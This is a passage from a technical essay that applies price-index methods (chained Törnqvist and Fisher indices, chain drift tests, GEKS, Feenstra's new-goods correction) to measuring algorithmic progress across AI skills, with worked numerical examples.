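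| Index | Gain first, then the shift in shares | Shift in shares first, then the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chained Törnqvist | 1.6 | 63 |
| Chained Fisher | 3.5 | 29 |
| Direct Törnqvist or Fisher | 10 | 10 |

Economists call this *path dependence*, because the level of the index depends on how conditions change between two dates as well as on the conditions at those dates. The chained Fisher index is less sensitive to the path than the Törnqvist here, but its two results still differ by a factor of about 8.

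The case of reasoning models resembles the first column. They brought a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics questions before they had much of the traffic on OpenRouter. With traffic as a crude weight, a tenfold gain at a share of 1% would raise the index by about 2%, while the same gain at the later share of 50% would raise it by a factor of 3.2. People usually start using AI for a skill after it has become good at it, so a chained index with short links tends to give breakthroughs the small weights the skills had beforehand.

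In 1973, Hulten worked out when the order makes no difference. Each skill's share must depend only on current unit compute costs, and all the shares must be slopes of a single function of those costs. In symbols, there must be a function φ such that

s_i = ∂ ln φ(c) / ∂ ln c_i for every skill i

where c stands for the full list of unit compute costs. The sum Σ s_i d ln c_i is then simply d ln φ, so everything that happens between the two dates cancels out:

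M = φ(old costs) / φ(new costs)

Mathematicians call φ a *potential function*. Height on a mountain is an example. Two hikers who take different trails from the same hut to the same summit gain the same height, because height depends only on where they are, but the distance they walk depends on the trail.

The earlier user who always splits compute equally between text prediction and software work meets the condition, with φ = 2 × √(c_1 × c_2). The value of φ falls from 16 to 4, so the multiplier is 4 whether text or software improves first.

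This φ is the least compute that provides one unit of usefulness. Preferences must be stable and homothetic for it to depend only on the compute each skill requires. The same two conditions put the true multiplier between Laspeyres and Paasche. Consumer preferences are not homothetic, because people spend a smaller share of their budget on food as they get richer. In Britain, that share fell from 25% to 15% between 1975 and 1999. Oulton therefore argues that chaining reduces substitution bias but adds a "path-dependence bias".

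Oulton also found a way to correct it, by estimating how spending shares respond to total spending and then calculating what the shares would have been at a fixed standard of living. For 70 groups of British products between 1974 and 2004, the choice of which year's standard to hold fixed had a significant effect, even during the low inflation after 1990. An AI model provider with detailed sales records could attempt the same correction, but it would work only if customers' underlying preferences had not changed.

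A shift in which skills matter violates Hulten's condition more directly when something other than costs causes it. In the example with the 100-fold gain, reasoning's share moves from 10% to 90% while every unit compute cost stays the same. A function has only one slope at a given point, so the slope of φ cannot be both 10% and 90% at the same costs. Such shifts are common in AI. For example, an employer may start requiring its programmers to use agents, or a developer may make a reasoning model the default for all its customers. In an index of training compute, analysts assign the shares themselves, so they cause such a shift whenever they revise their weights when costs haven't changed.

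Hulten's advice for cases that nobody can correct is to "simply live with the suspicion of non-uniqueness". An index builder who knows roughly when a gain occurred, but not how the shares moved around that time, can at least calculate the index for the earliest and latest plausible orders of events. If the results are as far apart as 1.6 and 63, reporting a single figure would be misleading.

### The debate over chaining

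Chaining began as a solution to the problem of new goods. Julius Lehr proposed it in 1885, and the English economist Alfred Marhsall did so independently two years later. Marshall observed that a new product usually starts out scarce and expensive. A chained index can include its falling price year by year, but a direct comparison with a distant year has to leave it out because it had no price then. Divisia thought chaining was the only logical way to make long comparisons, and his examples of new goods included submarines, aircraft and the potato. The problem is acute in AI. No method from 2019 could have completed a long software project at any realistic cost, so a direct comparison between 2019 and 2026 gives no finite multiplier for that skill.

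Chaining also has an advantage when the list of skills stays the same. Diewert and colleagues ask why data from a distant base year should affect a comparison between two later years. If algorithms stopped improving after year 1 of the running example while users' shares kept shifting as before, the direct Paasche multiplier would still rise from 3.15 to 4.05, a 29% gain in a year without progress. The direct Fisher multiplier would rise by 13%. The chained index would correctly stay the same with any of the four formulas. So would the direct Laspeyres index, since its basket never changes.

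Irving Fisher, who gave the chain system its name, praised it in 1911 for letting statisticians keep the weights up to date, but by 1922 he preferred a fixed base. In 1993, Diewert reviewed this history and several more complicated alternatives. He found no clear winner but said he would vote for a chained Fisher index if he had to choose.

*Bortkiewicz on Chain Indices and Irving Fisher's Reversal Tests* (von der Lippe, 2015) makes the most thorough case against chaining. It revives the arguments of Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, a statistician who criticised Fisher in the 1920s. Bortkiewicz held that figures for different years are comparable only if the weights stay constant. When statisticians replace the weights every year, the long-run figure depends on a "foreign element", the prices and quantities of the years in between.

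He illustrated this with two goods. The price of the first goes from 2 to 1 to 6, and the quantities are 16, 18 and 4. The price of the second goes from 1 to 2 to 3, and the quantities are 10, 30 and 20. Both prices have tripled, so a direct Laspeyres, Paasche or Fisher index gives exactly 3, but the chained Fisher index gives only 2.2. The Fisher formula treats the two dates in each link equally, but that is not enough to make the whole chain reliable.

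A given formula also yields only one direct index between two dates, but many possible chained indices. Linking every second year will generally give a different result from linking every year. In an earlier paper, *A Critique of International Recommendations Concerning Price Index Formulas*, von der Lippe (1999) objected that the international guidelines had abandoned pure price comparison for formulas that are hard to interpret.

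Defenders of chaining can reply that the long-run figure does have an interpretation. Diewert and colleagues describe conditions under which a chained Fisher index approximates a cost-of-living index that includes the effect of changing preferences. Such an index need not return to 1 when prices return to their starting levels, because preferences may have changed in the meantime. The result requires small gaps between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices within each link, and it rules out cycles.

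Accepting this reply for an index of algorithmic progress means accepting much of Bortkiewicz's point. A figure that mixes changes in what users want with improvements in algorithms overstates or understates what researchers have achieved.

Every index formula requires a choice between constant and current weights. For the chained and direct results to agree on any data, the index must be a ratio of two numbers, one calculated for each date. If the index must also show no change whenever costs stay the same, both numbers can depend only on costs. How much people use each skill then can't affect the index, so the weights can't change with usage from year to year.

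O'Donnell (2026), in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*, puts consistency first and requires path independence, which chained Fisher and Törnqvist indices lack. The paper's alternatives include indices that use one set of weights for all dates, such as the average shares over the whole period.

Applied to the running example, that method gives average shares of 50% for text prediction, 28% for reasoning and 22% for agentic work. The multiplier is 2.97 in each year and 8.81 over both. The two-year result is almost the same as with chaining, but the gains no longer appear to accelerate. However, data for a third year would change the averages, so we would need to revise all the earlier figures. The average shares also describe a mix of work that users may not have wanted in any particular year.

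### Reading a chained figure

Each link in a chained index measures how much a year's improvements reduce the compute needed for the work people were doing around that time. In the running example, the Törnqvist links are 2.61 for the first year and 3.36 for the second. A company that wants to know how much more work recent progress lets it do with its computing budget needs this kind of figure, because the weights from several years ago are irrelevant to that question.

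The chained total of 8.75 combines those yearly gains. It does not mean that a particular set of tasks now needs 8.75 times less compute. The gain is still 4.73 for the old mix of work and 17.65 for the new mix. Measuring how much better the latest methods are by one constant standard requires choosing a basket, stating what is in it, and comparing the first and last dates directly.

A Törnqvist link can never exceed the multiplier of the fastest-improving skill. The yearly figure rose from 2.61 to 3.36, but if the three skills keep improving at their current rates, it can only approach 5 as agentic work's share grows toward 100%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the multipliers and the shares separately rather than extrapolate from past yearly figures.

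## Testing for chain drift and reducing it

Chaining works well while costs and shares keep moving in one direction. If they move away and then return to their starting values, the chained index may not return to its original level, and every later value will include that error. This is called *chain drift*. It is the least debatable form of path dependence, because the combined multiplier over such a round trip should be 1.

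### The multiperiod identity test

Correa Walsh proposed the standard test in 1901. The IMF's *Chain Drift Problem and Multilateral Indices* gives a version for three dates:

M(0,1) × M(1,2) × M(2,0) = 1

M(0,1) is the combined multiplier from date 0 to date 1, and so on. The last link runs from the latest date back to the first, as if all costs and shares had returned to their starting values. With more dates, one multiplies all the ordinary links together and then multiplies by the return link. Swapping the two dates in the Fisher or Törnqvist formula gives the inverse multiplier, so for these formulas the test result is the chained multiplier divided by the direct one. In the three-skill example, the Törnqvist result is 8.75/8.94, or 0.98.

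To illustrate the test, suppose text prediction and software work each take half of all spending at the start. The unit cost of software work falls to a quarter of its original level at date 1 and returns to that level at date 2, while the cost of text prediction never changes. Users might respond promptly, so that software's share of spending rises to 80% at date 1 and returns to 50% at date 2. Or they might respond one period late, so that its share stays at 50% at date 1, rises to 80% at date 2 and returns to 50% at date 3.

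With a prompt response, the Laspeyres links are

1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5) = 1.6 and 1 / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2) = 0.29

and their product is 0.47. The compute needed appears to have more than doubled, although nothing has changed. Laspeyres gives software a weight of 50% when it becomes cheaper and 80% when it becomes dearer again. Paasche does the opposite, and its links of 3.4 and 0.625 multiply to 2.13. The two errors cancel in the Fisher index, which ends at exactly 1.

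Chained Fisher and Törnqvist indexes also drift when the response to a cost change comes late. Software's average share is 50% in the first link and 65% in the second, so the Törnqvist links are 4^0.5 = 2 and 4^(−0.65) = 0.41. Costs do not change in the third link, so it equals 1, and the chained Törnqvist multiplier ends at 0.81 instead of 1.

| Formula | Prompt response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
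| Laspeyres | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Paasche | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Fisher | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Törnqvist | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Paasche's 1.00 in the last column is a coincidence. With a late share of 70% instead of 80%, it would end at 1.19.

For the Törnqvist index, a simple rule covers all such cases. If a skill's multiplier is too high by a factor r at one date only, the lasting effect on the index is

r^((share before − share after) / 2)

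where the two shares are those at the dates just before and just after. The share at the date itself cancels out. With a prompt response, both shares are 50% and the effect is 1. With a late response, they are 50% and 80%, and the effect is 4^(−0.15), or 0.81. Five such episodes would take the index down to 0.35.

The error can also go the other way. Shoppers who stock up during a sale buy less than usual afterwards, so the share after the sale might be 20% instead of 80%. The rule then gives 4^0.15, or 1.23. Von Auer (2024) describes both patterns for consumer prices, where the signs are reversed. Stockpiling makes a chained price index drift down, and consumers who adjust their purchases gradually make it drift up.

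### Where reversals could come from in AI data

Published training methods remain available, so the true training compute needed to reach a threshold should almost never rise, but correcting an error can make the recorded figure rise. Suppose the model that reached a mathematics threshold with the least compute used 10^24 FLOP, and testers later discover that a grading fault inflated its score. Without that model, the least compute might be 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An analyst who enters the correction only at the newest date records a fourfold gain followed by a fourfold loss.

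Estimates of training compute can have the same effect. Many developers do not publish how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it from chips, training time and model size. If an index uses the latest model at each date, an estimate that is four times too low looks like a large efficiency gain that disappears with the next model. An index that uses the lowest figure so far avoids the reversal but keeps the error until somebody corrects it.

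Such errors distort the index most when shares change quickly, as programming's share of OpenRouter tokens did in 2025, rising from about 11% to more than 50%. If an analyst made links at the start, middle and end of that year, and the middle estimate put the cost of programming at a quarter of its true value, the rule gives a factor of 4^((0.11 − 0.50)/2), or 0.76. The index would therefore end the year 24% too low, even though the analyst had already corrected the estimate.

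Inference prices can fall and then rise again, for example when a company discounts a new model for its launch. Users often adopt a tool months after its price falls, because they have to test it and change their software first. If the discount has ended by then, their late response makes the multiplier drift down. But a company with a backlog of old code to translate might run the whole job during the discount and buy little afterwards, which resembles stockpiling and makes the multiplier drift up.

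### Drift or a lasting change in weights?

A chained index can legitimately differ from a direct one because it updates the weights. In the three-skill example, the chained Laspeyres multiplier is 6.08 and the direct one is 4.73, although no cost or share reverses. Removing that difference would defeat the purpose of updating the weights.

The late response is harder to classify while it is happening. At date 2, costs are back to normal, software's share is 80%, and the chained Törnqvist multiplier is 0.81. If the share returns to 50% at the next date, 0.81 is clearly drift. If it stays at 80%, the multiperiod identity test can't determine whether 0.81 is drift, because the shares have not returned to their starting values.

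The statistician Jacek Białek discusses a stricter *identity test*, in which an index should return to its old value when prices do, even if quantities do not. The chained Törnqvist index fails this test here. It is hard to defend the failure in an index of algorithmic efficiency by the usual argument that changed preferences can justify a result other than 1. Every skill needs as much compute as it did at the start, so a figure of 0.81 does not reflect a change in the algorithms.

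One way to tell the two apart is to drop each date in turn and recalculate. Without date 1, the late response gives a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.81, so that date accounts for the whole gap. Dropping the middle date from the three-skill example only changes the Törnqvist result from 8.75 to 8.94.

### Drift in official and supermarket data

National statistics suggest that drift is small when an index combines broad categories. From December 1999 to December 2017, the official American index with monthly Törnqvist links drifted upwards by about 0.11% a year, or 2.1% in total, relative to a multilateral index (one that uses all the dates together). The multiperiod identity test, applied to every pair of start and end months, gives average drift of 0.05% a year, with upward and downward drift about equally common. With monthly Laspeyres links, the average is 1% a year, and the drift is upward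 for 99% of the pairs. Klick, in *Measurement of Chain Drift in the Chained CPI‐U*, also concludes that the Törnqvist formula can combine representative weights with little drift.

The results depend on the starting month. For the period ending in December 2017, the Törnqvist index appears to have drifted by 5% if the comparison starts in December 1999, but by only −0.2% if it starts in January 2000. People shop differently in December, so a direct comparison from that month uses unusual weights. An AI index that starts in the month of a major launch could have a similar problem, so it makes sense to repeat the test from several starting dates.

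Low drift in the total can also hide large drift in its parts. For fresh fruit, whose prices and purchases swing with the seasons, the chained American index shows prices falling by 24% over the 18 years, while a direct index shows them rising by 37%. Chained and direct results differed by more than 10% in 11% of 70 categories.

Drift is much worse in data on individual products. In *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025) used the purchases of about 30,000 British households a year from 2012 to 2019, covering 178 categories of food, drink and household supplies. A monthly chained Törnqvist index shows prices falling by 16%, while their preferred multilateral index shows a rise of 2.5%. In ten categories the chained index falls by more than half, which they consider implausible.

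A direct index avoids drift but handles new products poorly. In the median category, only 32% of spending in December 2019 went to items that the households had also bought in January 2012. The direct Törnqvist index still ended close to the multilateral index for all goods together, which makes it more likely that the error was in the chained index.

In line with these findings, *Imputation CCDI Index Revisited* (2019) calls the usual advice to chain good as long as prices and quantities follow smooth trends, which they often do not in shop data. An AI index with three or four broad skills and yearly links is more like the American total than like supermarket data, while a monthly index of individual model prices is more like the supermarket data.

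### Electronics that improve quickly

Consumer electronics are a closer parallel to AI than groceries. In *Do Price Deflators for High-Tech Goods Overstate Quality Change?*, Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler (2024) studied monthly US sales of individual models in six categories from January 2011 to December 2020. They compared a chained Törnqvist index with a regression that pools all the months.

| Product | Chained Törnqvist, change per year | Pooled regression, change per year |
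|---|---|---|
| Televisions | −26.9% | −17.5% |
| Tablets | −16.7% | −13.8% |
| Notebook computers | −15.7% | −7.6% |
| Desktop computers | −11.6% | −5.7% |
| Dot matrix printers | +0.5% | +0.2% |
| Calculators | 0.0% | +1.2% |

At the chained rate, television prices would have fallen by a factor of about 22 over the decade, compared with about 7 in the regression. The gap is large for the four products that were improving fast and small for the two older technologies.

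Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler trace the gap to the life cycle of a model. The regression gives each model a reference price, which is its average price over its life after allowing for general inflation. The difference between the monthly changes in the two indices is then

regression − chained = Σ (change in share) × (average log price − reference price)

where the average covers the two months in each link. A new television starts out expensive and gains market share, so both factors are positive. Later it is cheap and loses share, so both are negative and their product is again positive. The regression therefore falls more slowly than the chained index at both stages.

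Chain drift can occur even when buyers don't stockpile. In *Multilateral Methods, Substitution Bias, and Chain Drift*, Melser and Webster (2021) used real shop prices to simulate the quantities that consumers with known, stable preferences would buy. They found significant drift even in chained indices built for exactly those preferences, and they attribute it to life-cycle pricing, especially clearance sales. A clearance price lowers the index, but the product then disappears, so its price never rises again to reverse the fall.

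Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler did not remove outliers from their electronics data, and the gap they found counts as drift only if the regression is right. They also restrict their conclusion to goods with this life cycle. They note that IT services do not show the pattern, even when quality improves quickly, and selling answers from an AI model is a service. In the official American data, the information technology category even drifted the other way: the chained index fell 79% and the direct one fell 83%. An index builder therefore cannot assume that chaining exaggerates AI progress, but anyone with sales data can check whether AI models gain share while their prices are high and lose it when they are low.

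### Longer links and links between similar dates

The simplest remedy is to link less often. If the analyst skips date 1 in the two-skill example, neither kind of response causes drift. Averaging costs and shares over a quarter or a year is usually better than picking a single date, because an unusual month has less influence.

Longer links do not always eliminate chain drift. In the British data, quarterly links reduced the drift, but the chained index still ended well below the multilateral one. *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes*, which covers 19 supermarket categories, found downward drift in superlative indices with monthly and sometimes even quarterly data. The choice of weekly, monthly or quarterly data changed the superlative indices by between 0.28% and 29.73%, and other indices by up to 46,463.71%. Longer links also widen the gap between Laspeyres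 and Paasche, which loses some of the benefit of chaining.

Another remedy is to link each new date to the earlier date it most resembles. Fox and colleagues tested a measure of resemblance that Diewert recommends. To compare two dates, we value the first date's quantities at the second date's costs and calculate the resulting shares. We subtract the first date's actual shares, square the differences and add them up. Then we do the same with the dates swapped and add the two totals. The result lies between 0 and 2, and is 0 if all costs differ by the same factor.

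In the late response, software's share at date 0 is 50%. If users bought the same quantities at date 1's costs, its share would be 20%. The error is 0.3 for each of the two skills, so the squared errors add up to 0.18. Swapping the dates gives another 0.18, for a total of 0.36. Date 2 also scores 0.36 against date 1, but it scores 0 against date 0 because all costs are the same at both dates. The method therefore links date 2 directly to date 0, and the index returns to 1.

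Similarity linking helped much less with real products. In the median British category, the chained index understated inflation by 0.13 percentage points a month with ordinary links and by 0.09 points with similarity links. The most similar month was often the previous one, so the two methods often made the same links. The same would probably happen in AI, where compute requirements fall steadily and the previous date is usually the most similar. Similarity linking is more useful for catching a large error that somebody soon corrects.

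### GEKS

Multilateral indices were a solution to a different problem, comparing prices among many countries at once. A comparison of France with Japan should not depend on whether it goes through Germany. The same requirement applies to dates. The *GEKS* method takes its name from Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc, and it has three steps:

1. Choose a two-date formula, such as Törnqvist, and calculate a direct multiplier between every pair of dates.
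2. To compare dates 0 and t, go through each date k in turn, including 0 and t themselves, and calculate M(0,k) × M(k,t).
3. Take the geometric mean of all these products.

With N dates the formula is

M_GEKS(0,t) = [product over all k of M(0,k) × M(k,t)]^(1/N)

GEKS can use any two-date formula that gives inverse results forwards and backwards. The GEKS multiplier is a ratio of two numbers, one for each date, so chained and direct comparisons agree exactly. If all costs and shares return to their starting values, the index does too. Economists also call GEKS with the Törnqvist formula the CCDI index.

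For the late response, the Törnqvist multiplier from date 0 to date 3 is 1 by every route except the original chain through both date 1 and date 2. GEKS never uses that chain because its routes have at most one intermediate stop. The following table compares GEKS with the chained index and the pooled regression.

| Date | Software's unit cost | Software's share | Chained Törnqvist | GEKS | Pooled regression |
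|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GEKS and the regression remove the drift at date 3, so they pass the multiperiod identity test. They fail the stricter test because neither gives 1 at date 2, when costs have returned to their starting levels but shares have not.

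The choice of formula inside GEKS affects how much bad data distorts the index. In the British study, the recorded quantities of three flavoured milk products changed sharply in one month, perhaps because somebody changed the units. GEKS with Törnqvist fell by 2.5% that month, and GEKS with Fisher fell by 43%. Spending on the products had barely changed, so the Törnqvist formula, which uses spending shares, was less sensitive to the error. Compute estimates for AI models contain many errors of this kind, but Törnqvist does not help when the error is in the unit cost.

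### Revising the past

Adding a new date to a GEKS index changes its earlier values, because the new date provides another indirect comparison between each pair of earlier dates. In the late response, the multiplier for date 1 is 2.00 when the data end there. It becomes 2.14 when date 2 is added and 2.11 when date 3 is added, although the data for date 1 have not changed.

Statistical offices avoid such revisions because governments and companies use inflation figures in benefits and wage contracts. They calculate the multilateral index over a moving window, such as the latest 25 months, and add only the newest month to the published series, which is called *splicing*. The new window overlaps the old one in many months, and any of these can be used to link the two. *Substitution Bias in Multilateral Methods for CPI Construction using Scanner Data* (2017) recommends the *mean splice*, which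 averages over all the possible links, together with the Törnqvist version of GEKS.

Splicing brings back some drift. In the British data, a 25-month window with the mean splice gave a median error of 1.3 percentage points over the eight years, about a tenth of the error from ordinary monthly chaining. Drift was larger in categories where households bought many new products each year. AI models replace one another quickly, so a spliced index of individual models could well drift more than one of groceries.

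An index of algorithmic progress rarely needs splicing, because few contracts depend on it and researchers already revise their compute estimates and benchmark scores. Its publisher can recalculate the whole series with each update, as long as it dates every version and keeps the old ones available. A company or regulator that ties a rule to the index would need to specify a version. Otherwise, a revision could put a model over a limit even though the model hadn't changed.

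### The time-product-dummy regression

The pooled regression in the electronics study has the cumbersome name *weighted time-product-dummy* method. It explains every cost in the data with two sets of numbers:

ln c_i(t) = d(t) + g_i + error

Here c_i(t) is the unit cost of item i, a product or skill, at date t. d(t) measures the general level of costs at that date, and g_i measures how costly the item is relative to the others across all dates. A regression estimates d(t) and g_i by minimizing the squared errors, weighting each error by the item's share at that date. The multiplier from date 0 to date t is exp(d(0) − d(t)). There is only one d for each date, so the index can't drift.

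Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler answer several objections to using this regression as a benchmark. The regression implicitly restricts consumers' preferences, but they argue that an index for separating price changes from quantity changes does not need a theory of preferences. It also ignores products present at only one of two dates, which matters less when it pools many dates. Critics also say that it overfits the data and may not properly account for changes in quality, but Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler consider neither point fully proven.

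The assumption of a constant g_i is a more serious problem for an index of AI skills. It implies that the compute needed for one skill relative to another stays the same apart from random errors, but the skills in such an index improve at different rates year after year. The three-skill example shows the effect.

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained Törnqvist | 2.61 | 3.36 | 8.75 |
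| GEKS with Törnqvist | 2.63 | 3.38 | 8.88 |
| Pooled regression | 2.31 | 3.67 | 8.50 |

All three totals are within about 5% of one another, since there are no reversals to correct. But the regression makes progress look slower in the first year and faster in the second, although every skill improved at a constant rate. This could mislead a study of whether AI progress is accelerating. The regression is better suited to a single skill, where the items are competing models and a constant difference between them is more plausible.

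### When quality change enters the price index

Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler chose the regression partly because they believe GEKS has a fault of its own. A television's price depends on characteristics such as screen size, and statisticians can estimate how much each one adds to the price. A two-date Törnqvist index holds quality constant by using the average characteristics of the televisions sold at the two dates, so it measures only changes in what those characteristics cost.

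Each link in a chained index uses the average quality over its own two dates. Suppose one extra unit of quality adds 0.4 to the logarithm of a television's price at date 0, 0.2 at date 1 and 0.4 at date 2. The average television has one unit of quality at dates 0 and 1 and two units at date 2. The first link changes the log price by 1 × (−0.2) and the second by 1.5 × 0.2, so the chained index rises by 0.1 in logs, or about 10.5%. The direct index does not change, because quality costs the same at date 2 as at date 0. The apparent inflation in the chained index comes from buyers choosing better televisions between dates 1 and 2, which Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler call *comingling*.

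Two of the routes that GEKS averages amount to the direct comparison. The rest pass through a third date and have the same fault as a chain. With three dates, GEKS would have a third of the chain's error, or about 3.4%. With 100 dates, 98 of the 100 routes have this fault, though their errors may partly cancel. GEKS can therefore be free of drift and still count some quality change as price change, so a small gap between GEKS and a chained index does not prove that the chain is accurate.

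This is close to Bortkiewicz's objection that chaining makes an index depend on conditions in intermediate years. Someone who wants the index to follow what buyers currently choose may accept that dependence. For algorithmic progress, fixed thresholds remove much of the problem, because a unit compute cost already refers to one level of performance. The problem returns if an index covers several levels within a skill and users move from easier levels to harder ones.

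No method is an undisputed standard for judging the others. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* covers seven of the main multilateral methods. In simulations by Melser and Webster, where the true index was known, most methods deviated from it systematically, including those based on superlative formulas.

### Checks for an AI index

An index builder can look for drift in this order:

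1. List every case in which the training compute needed for a skill appears to rise. Look for a changed test, a corrected score or a poor compute estimate, and correct the whole history instead of only the newest date. For inference prices, look for temporary discounts as well.
2. Apply the multiperiod identity test to the chained index, starting from several different dates. Use Fisher or Törnqvist links, since Laspeyres and Paasche can fail even when shares respond promptly.
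3. If the result is far from 1, drop each date in turn. A single date that accounts for most of the gap probably contains an error or a temporary change. If no date stands out and the shares have moved for good, the gap is more likely to reflect new weights, and there is nothing to repair.
4. If temporary changes remain, try yearly links with costs and shares averaged over several months.
5. If yearly links still drift, or if users need monthly figures, calculate GEKS with the Törnqvist formula and publish dated revisions. Show the direct index beside it for any period in which the list of skills stays the same.

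## Adding new skills and dropping solved ones

To compare two dates, an index needs the compute required per unit of each skill at both dates. That figure doesn't exist for a skill that no system could perform at the earlier date. Another problem arises once every new system performs a skill perfectly, because its test can no longer show improvement. AI advances fast enough that an index running for more than a year or two will probably have both problems.

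### Infinite multipliers

ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019, is a good candidate for a skill with no earlier cost. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that language models improved on other tests for years as developers trained them with more data and compute, but that this approach did not work on ARC-AGI-1. Models made substantial progress only when developers taught them to reason before answering. In March 2026, the newest models without such reasoning still did poorly.

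If the threshold is a score of 80%, the compute that the older methods need to reach it, c_i(old), therefore looks infinite, and so does the multiplier c_i(old) / c_i(new). Nobody can test every amount of compute, so the true values might be finite but extremely large.

The standard formulas work badly with an infinite multiplier. Laspeyres weights each skill by its old share, which is zero for a skill that nobody could use, so the new skill has no effect on the index. Paasche multiplies the new share by infinity, so the index becomes infinite however small that share is. Fisher and Törnqvist also use the new shares, so they become infinite too.

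A chained index can avoid this by adding the skill one period late. Suppose agentic work becomes possible during year 1 and takes up 4% of spending by the end of that year. In year 2 the compute it needs falls by a factor of six and its share rises to 20%. No other skill improves in either year. The chained Törnqvist index leaves agentic work out of the first link, which is therefore 1. The average share in the second link is 12%, so that link is 6^0.12, or 1.24. The index includes the fall in compute during year 2 but not the gain from agentic work becoming possible. If the index builder waits until the end of year 2 to add the skill, the index also misses the fall in compute.

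One could also choose a threshold that the old methods could reach, such as fixing a ten-line bug instead of completing a week-long project. Every multiplier is then finite, but a gain on small bug fixes may be weak evidence of the gain on long projects.

### Guessing the missing cost

The economist John Hicks proposed a solution for consumer goods in 1940, and *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022) still takes it as the general approach. For a good that was not on sale at the earlier date, we fill in the *reservation price*, the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it. This price is consistent with the fact that people bought none, and it lets us use the usual formulas again.

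For AI, the equivalent is a reservation cost, the lowest unit compute cost at which users would give up on a skill. Suppose a new skill's share rises from 0 to 20% and no other skill improves. The result depends on our guess at the ratio of the reservation cost to the new cost.

| Guessed ratio of reservation cost to new cost | Laspeyres | Törnqvist | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 | 4.0 | 447 |
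| 10^12 | 1 | 15.8 | 447,000 |

The Törnqvist index gives the skill its average share of 10%, so the first guess multiplies the index by (10^6)^0.1, or 4.0. Fisher is far more sensitive to the guess because it includes the Paasche multiplier, which is about 200,000 for the first guess. Törnqvist is the better choice here, but a published figure still shouldn't differ by a factor of 4 between two arbitrary guesses.

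Guesses as high as 10^6 probably confuse the compute that old methods would have needed with the most that users would have paid. The old methods might well have needed a million times as much compute, but users would have given up on the skill long before paying a million times today's cost. For an index of inference prices, the price of human labour often limits what users would have paid. If a programmer charges $500 for a job that an agent now does equally well for $5, nobody would have paid an agent much more than $500. The ratio is then at most about 100, and the Törnqvist factor at most 100^0.1, or about 1.6. This limit does not apply to an index of training compute, where there is no purchase to compare with a programmer's fee.

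### Feenstra's correction

Feenstra (1994), in *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, found a way to avoid guessing the reservation price. The method needs only the new product's share of spending and the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how readily people replace one product with another.

For AI skills, σ is the percentage by which users increase their use of one skill relative to another when the first skill's relative cost falls by 1%. If σ is 2, halving the relative cost of software work quadruples its relative use, so relative spending on it doubles. If σ is 1, spending shares stay the same when relative costs change, as with the earlier user whose usefulness was √(text × software). If σ is below 1, a skill that becomes cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending.

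Feenstra assumed that σ is the same for every pair of products and never changes. The least compute that provides one unit of usefulness is then

K = [Σ b_i × c_i^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

where c_i is the unit compute cost of skill i and b_i describes how much users value it. When σ is above 1, the power 1 − σ is negative, so a skill with an infinite cost adds zero to the sum and K stays finite. Each skill's share of spending equals its part of the sum. If a new skill takes 20% of spending while the other costs stay the same, the old skills make up the remaining 80% of the sum, so the sum must have grown by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The arrival of the skill therefore multiplies the index by

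1.25^(1/(σ−1))

In general, the index builder calculates the multiplier for the skills available at both dates and corrects it:

M = M_common × (λ_old / λ_new)^(1/(σ−1))

Here λ_new is the share of spending at the new date on skills that already existed at the old date, and λ_old is the share of spending at the old date on skills that still exist at the new date. The formula is exact only if M_common is a geometric mean with a particular set of weights between the old and new shares, but Törnqvist is usually close.

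Diewert and Feenstra acknowledge that this method may overstate the gain because it assumes an infinite reservation cost. They compare it with a cautious alternative by the economist Jerry Hausman, who replaced the demand curve with a straight line tangent to it at the current price. The line reaches zero demand at a finite price, so it gives a lower bound on the gain for any convex demand curve. For a share of 20%, the bound is 1 + 0.125/σ.

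| σ | Feenstra's correction | Straight-line lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| 1.2 | 3.05 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 | 9.31 | 1.11 |

The two columns are close when users can easily replace the new skill with an old one, because the new skill's arrival then matters little. As σ falls towards 1, Feenstra's correction grows without limit. At exactly 1, every skill is indispensable. For the user with the square-root rule, no amount of text prediction makes up for having no software work at all, so the arrival of software work is infinitely valuable. The straight line, by contrast, implies a very low reservation cost, only about 1.6 times the new cost at σ = 2.

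The correction also gives a reason to admit a skill early. If σ is 2, a chained index that misses the arrival of agentic work loses a factor of 1.04 if it admits the skill at a 4% share, but 1.25 if it waits for a 20% share. If σ is 1.2, the losses are factors of 1.23 and 3.05.

### Why nobody knows σ for AI skills

Feenstra developed the method for American imports of six manufactured goods that new countries had begun to supply. *New Goods and Index Numbers*, an early version of the paper, found that including the new suppliers significantly lowered the price index for imports from developing countries. A shirt from one country is a fairly close substitute for a shirt from another. A new AI model for an existing skill is similar, but agentic work is more like a new kind of good, for which σ is likely to be lower and the correction much more sensitive to its value.

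To estimate σ, economists need many price changes and the purchases that followed. Diewert and Feenstra had both for frozen orange juice, with sales of 19 varieties over about three years in one store near Chicago. Their result depended heavily on the assumption of a single σ. With a more flexible description of preferences, the gains from new varieties were only about a sixth as large. They had expected a gap of not much more than a factor of two, but it was larger because shoppers in the flexible version were about three times as responsive to the prices of the new varieties. The flexible version has many more unknowns, and they consider it much harder for a statistical office to use.

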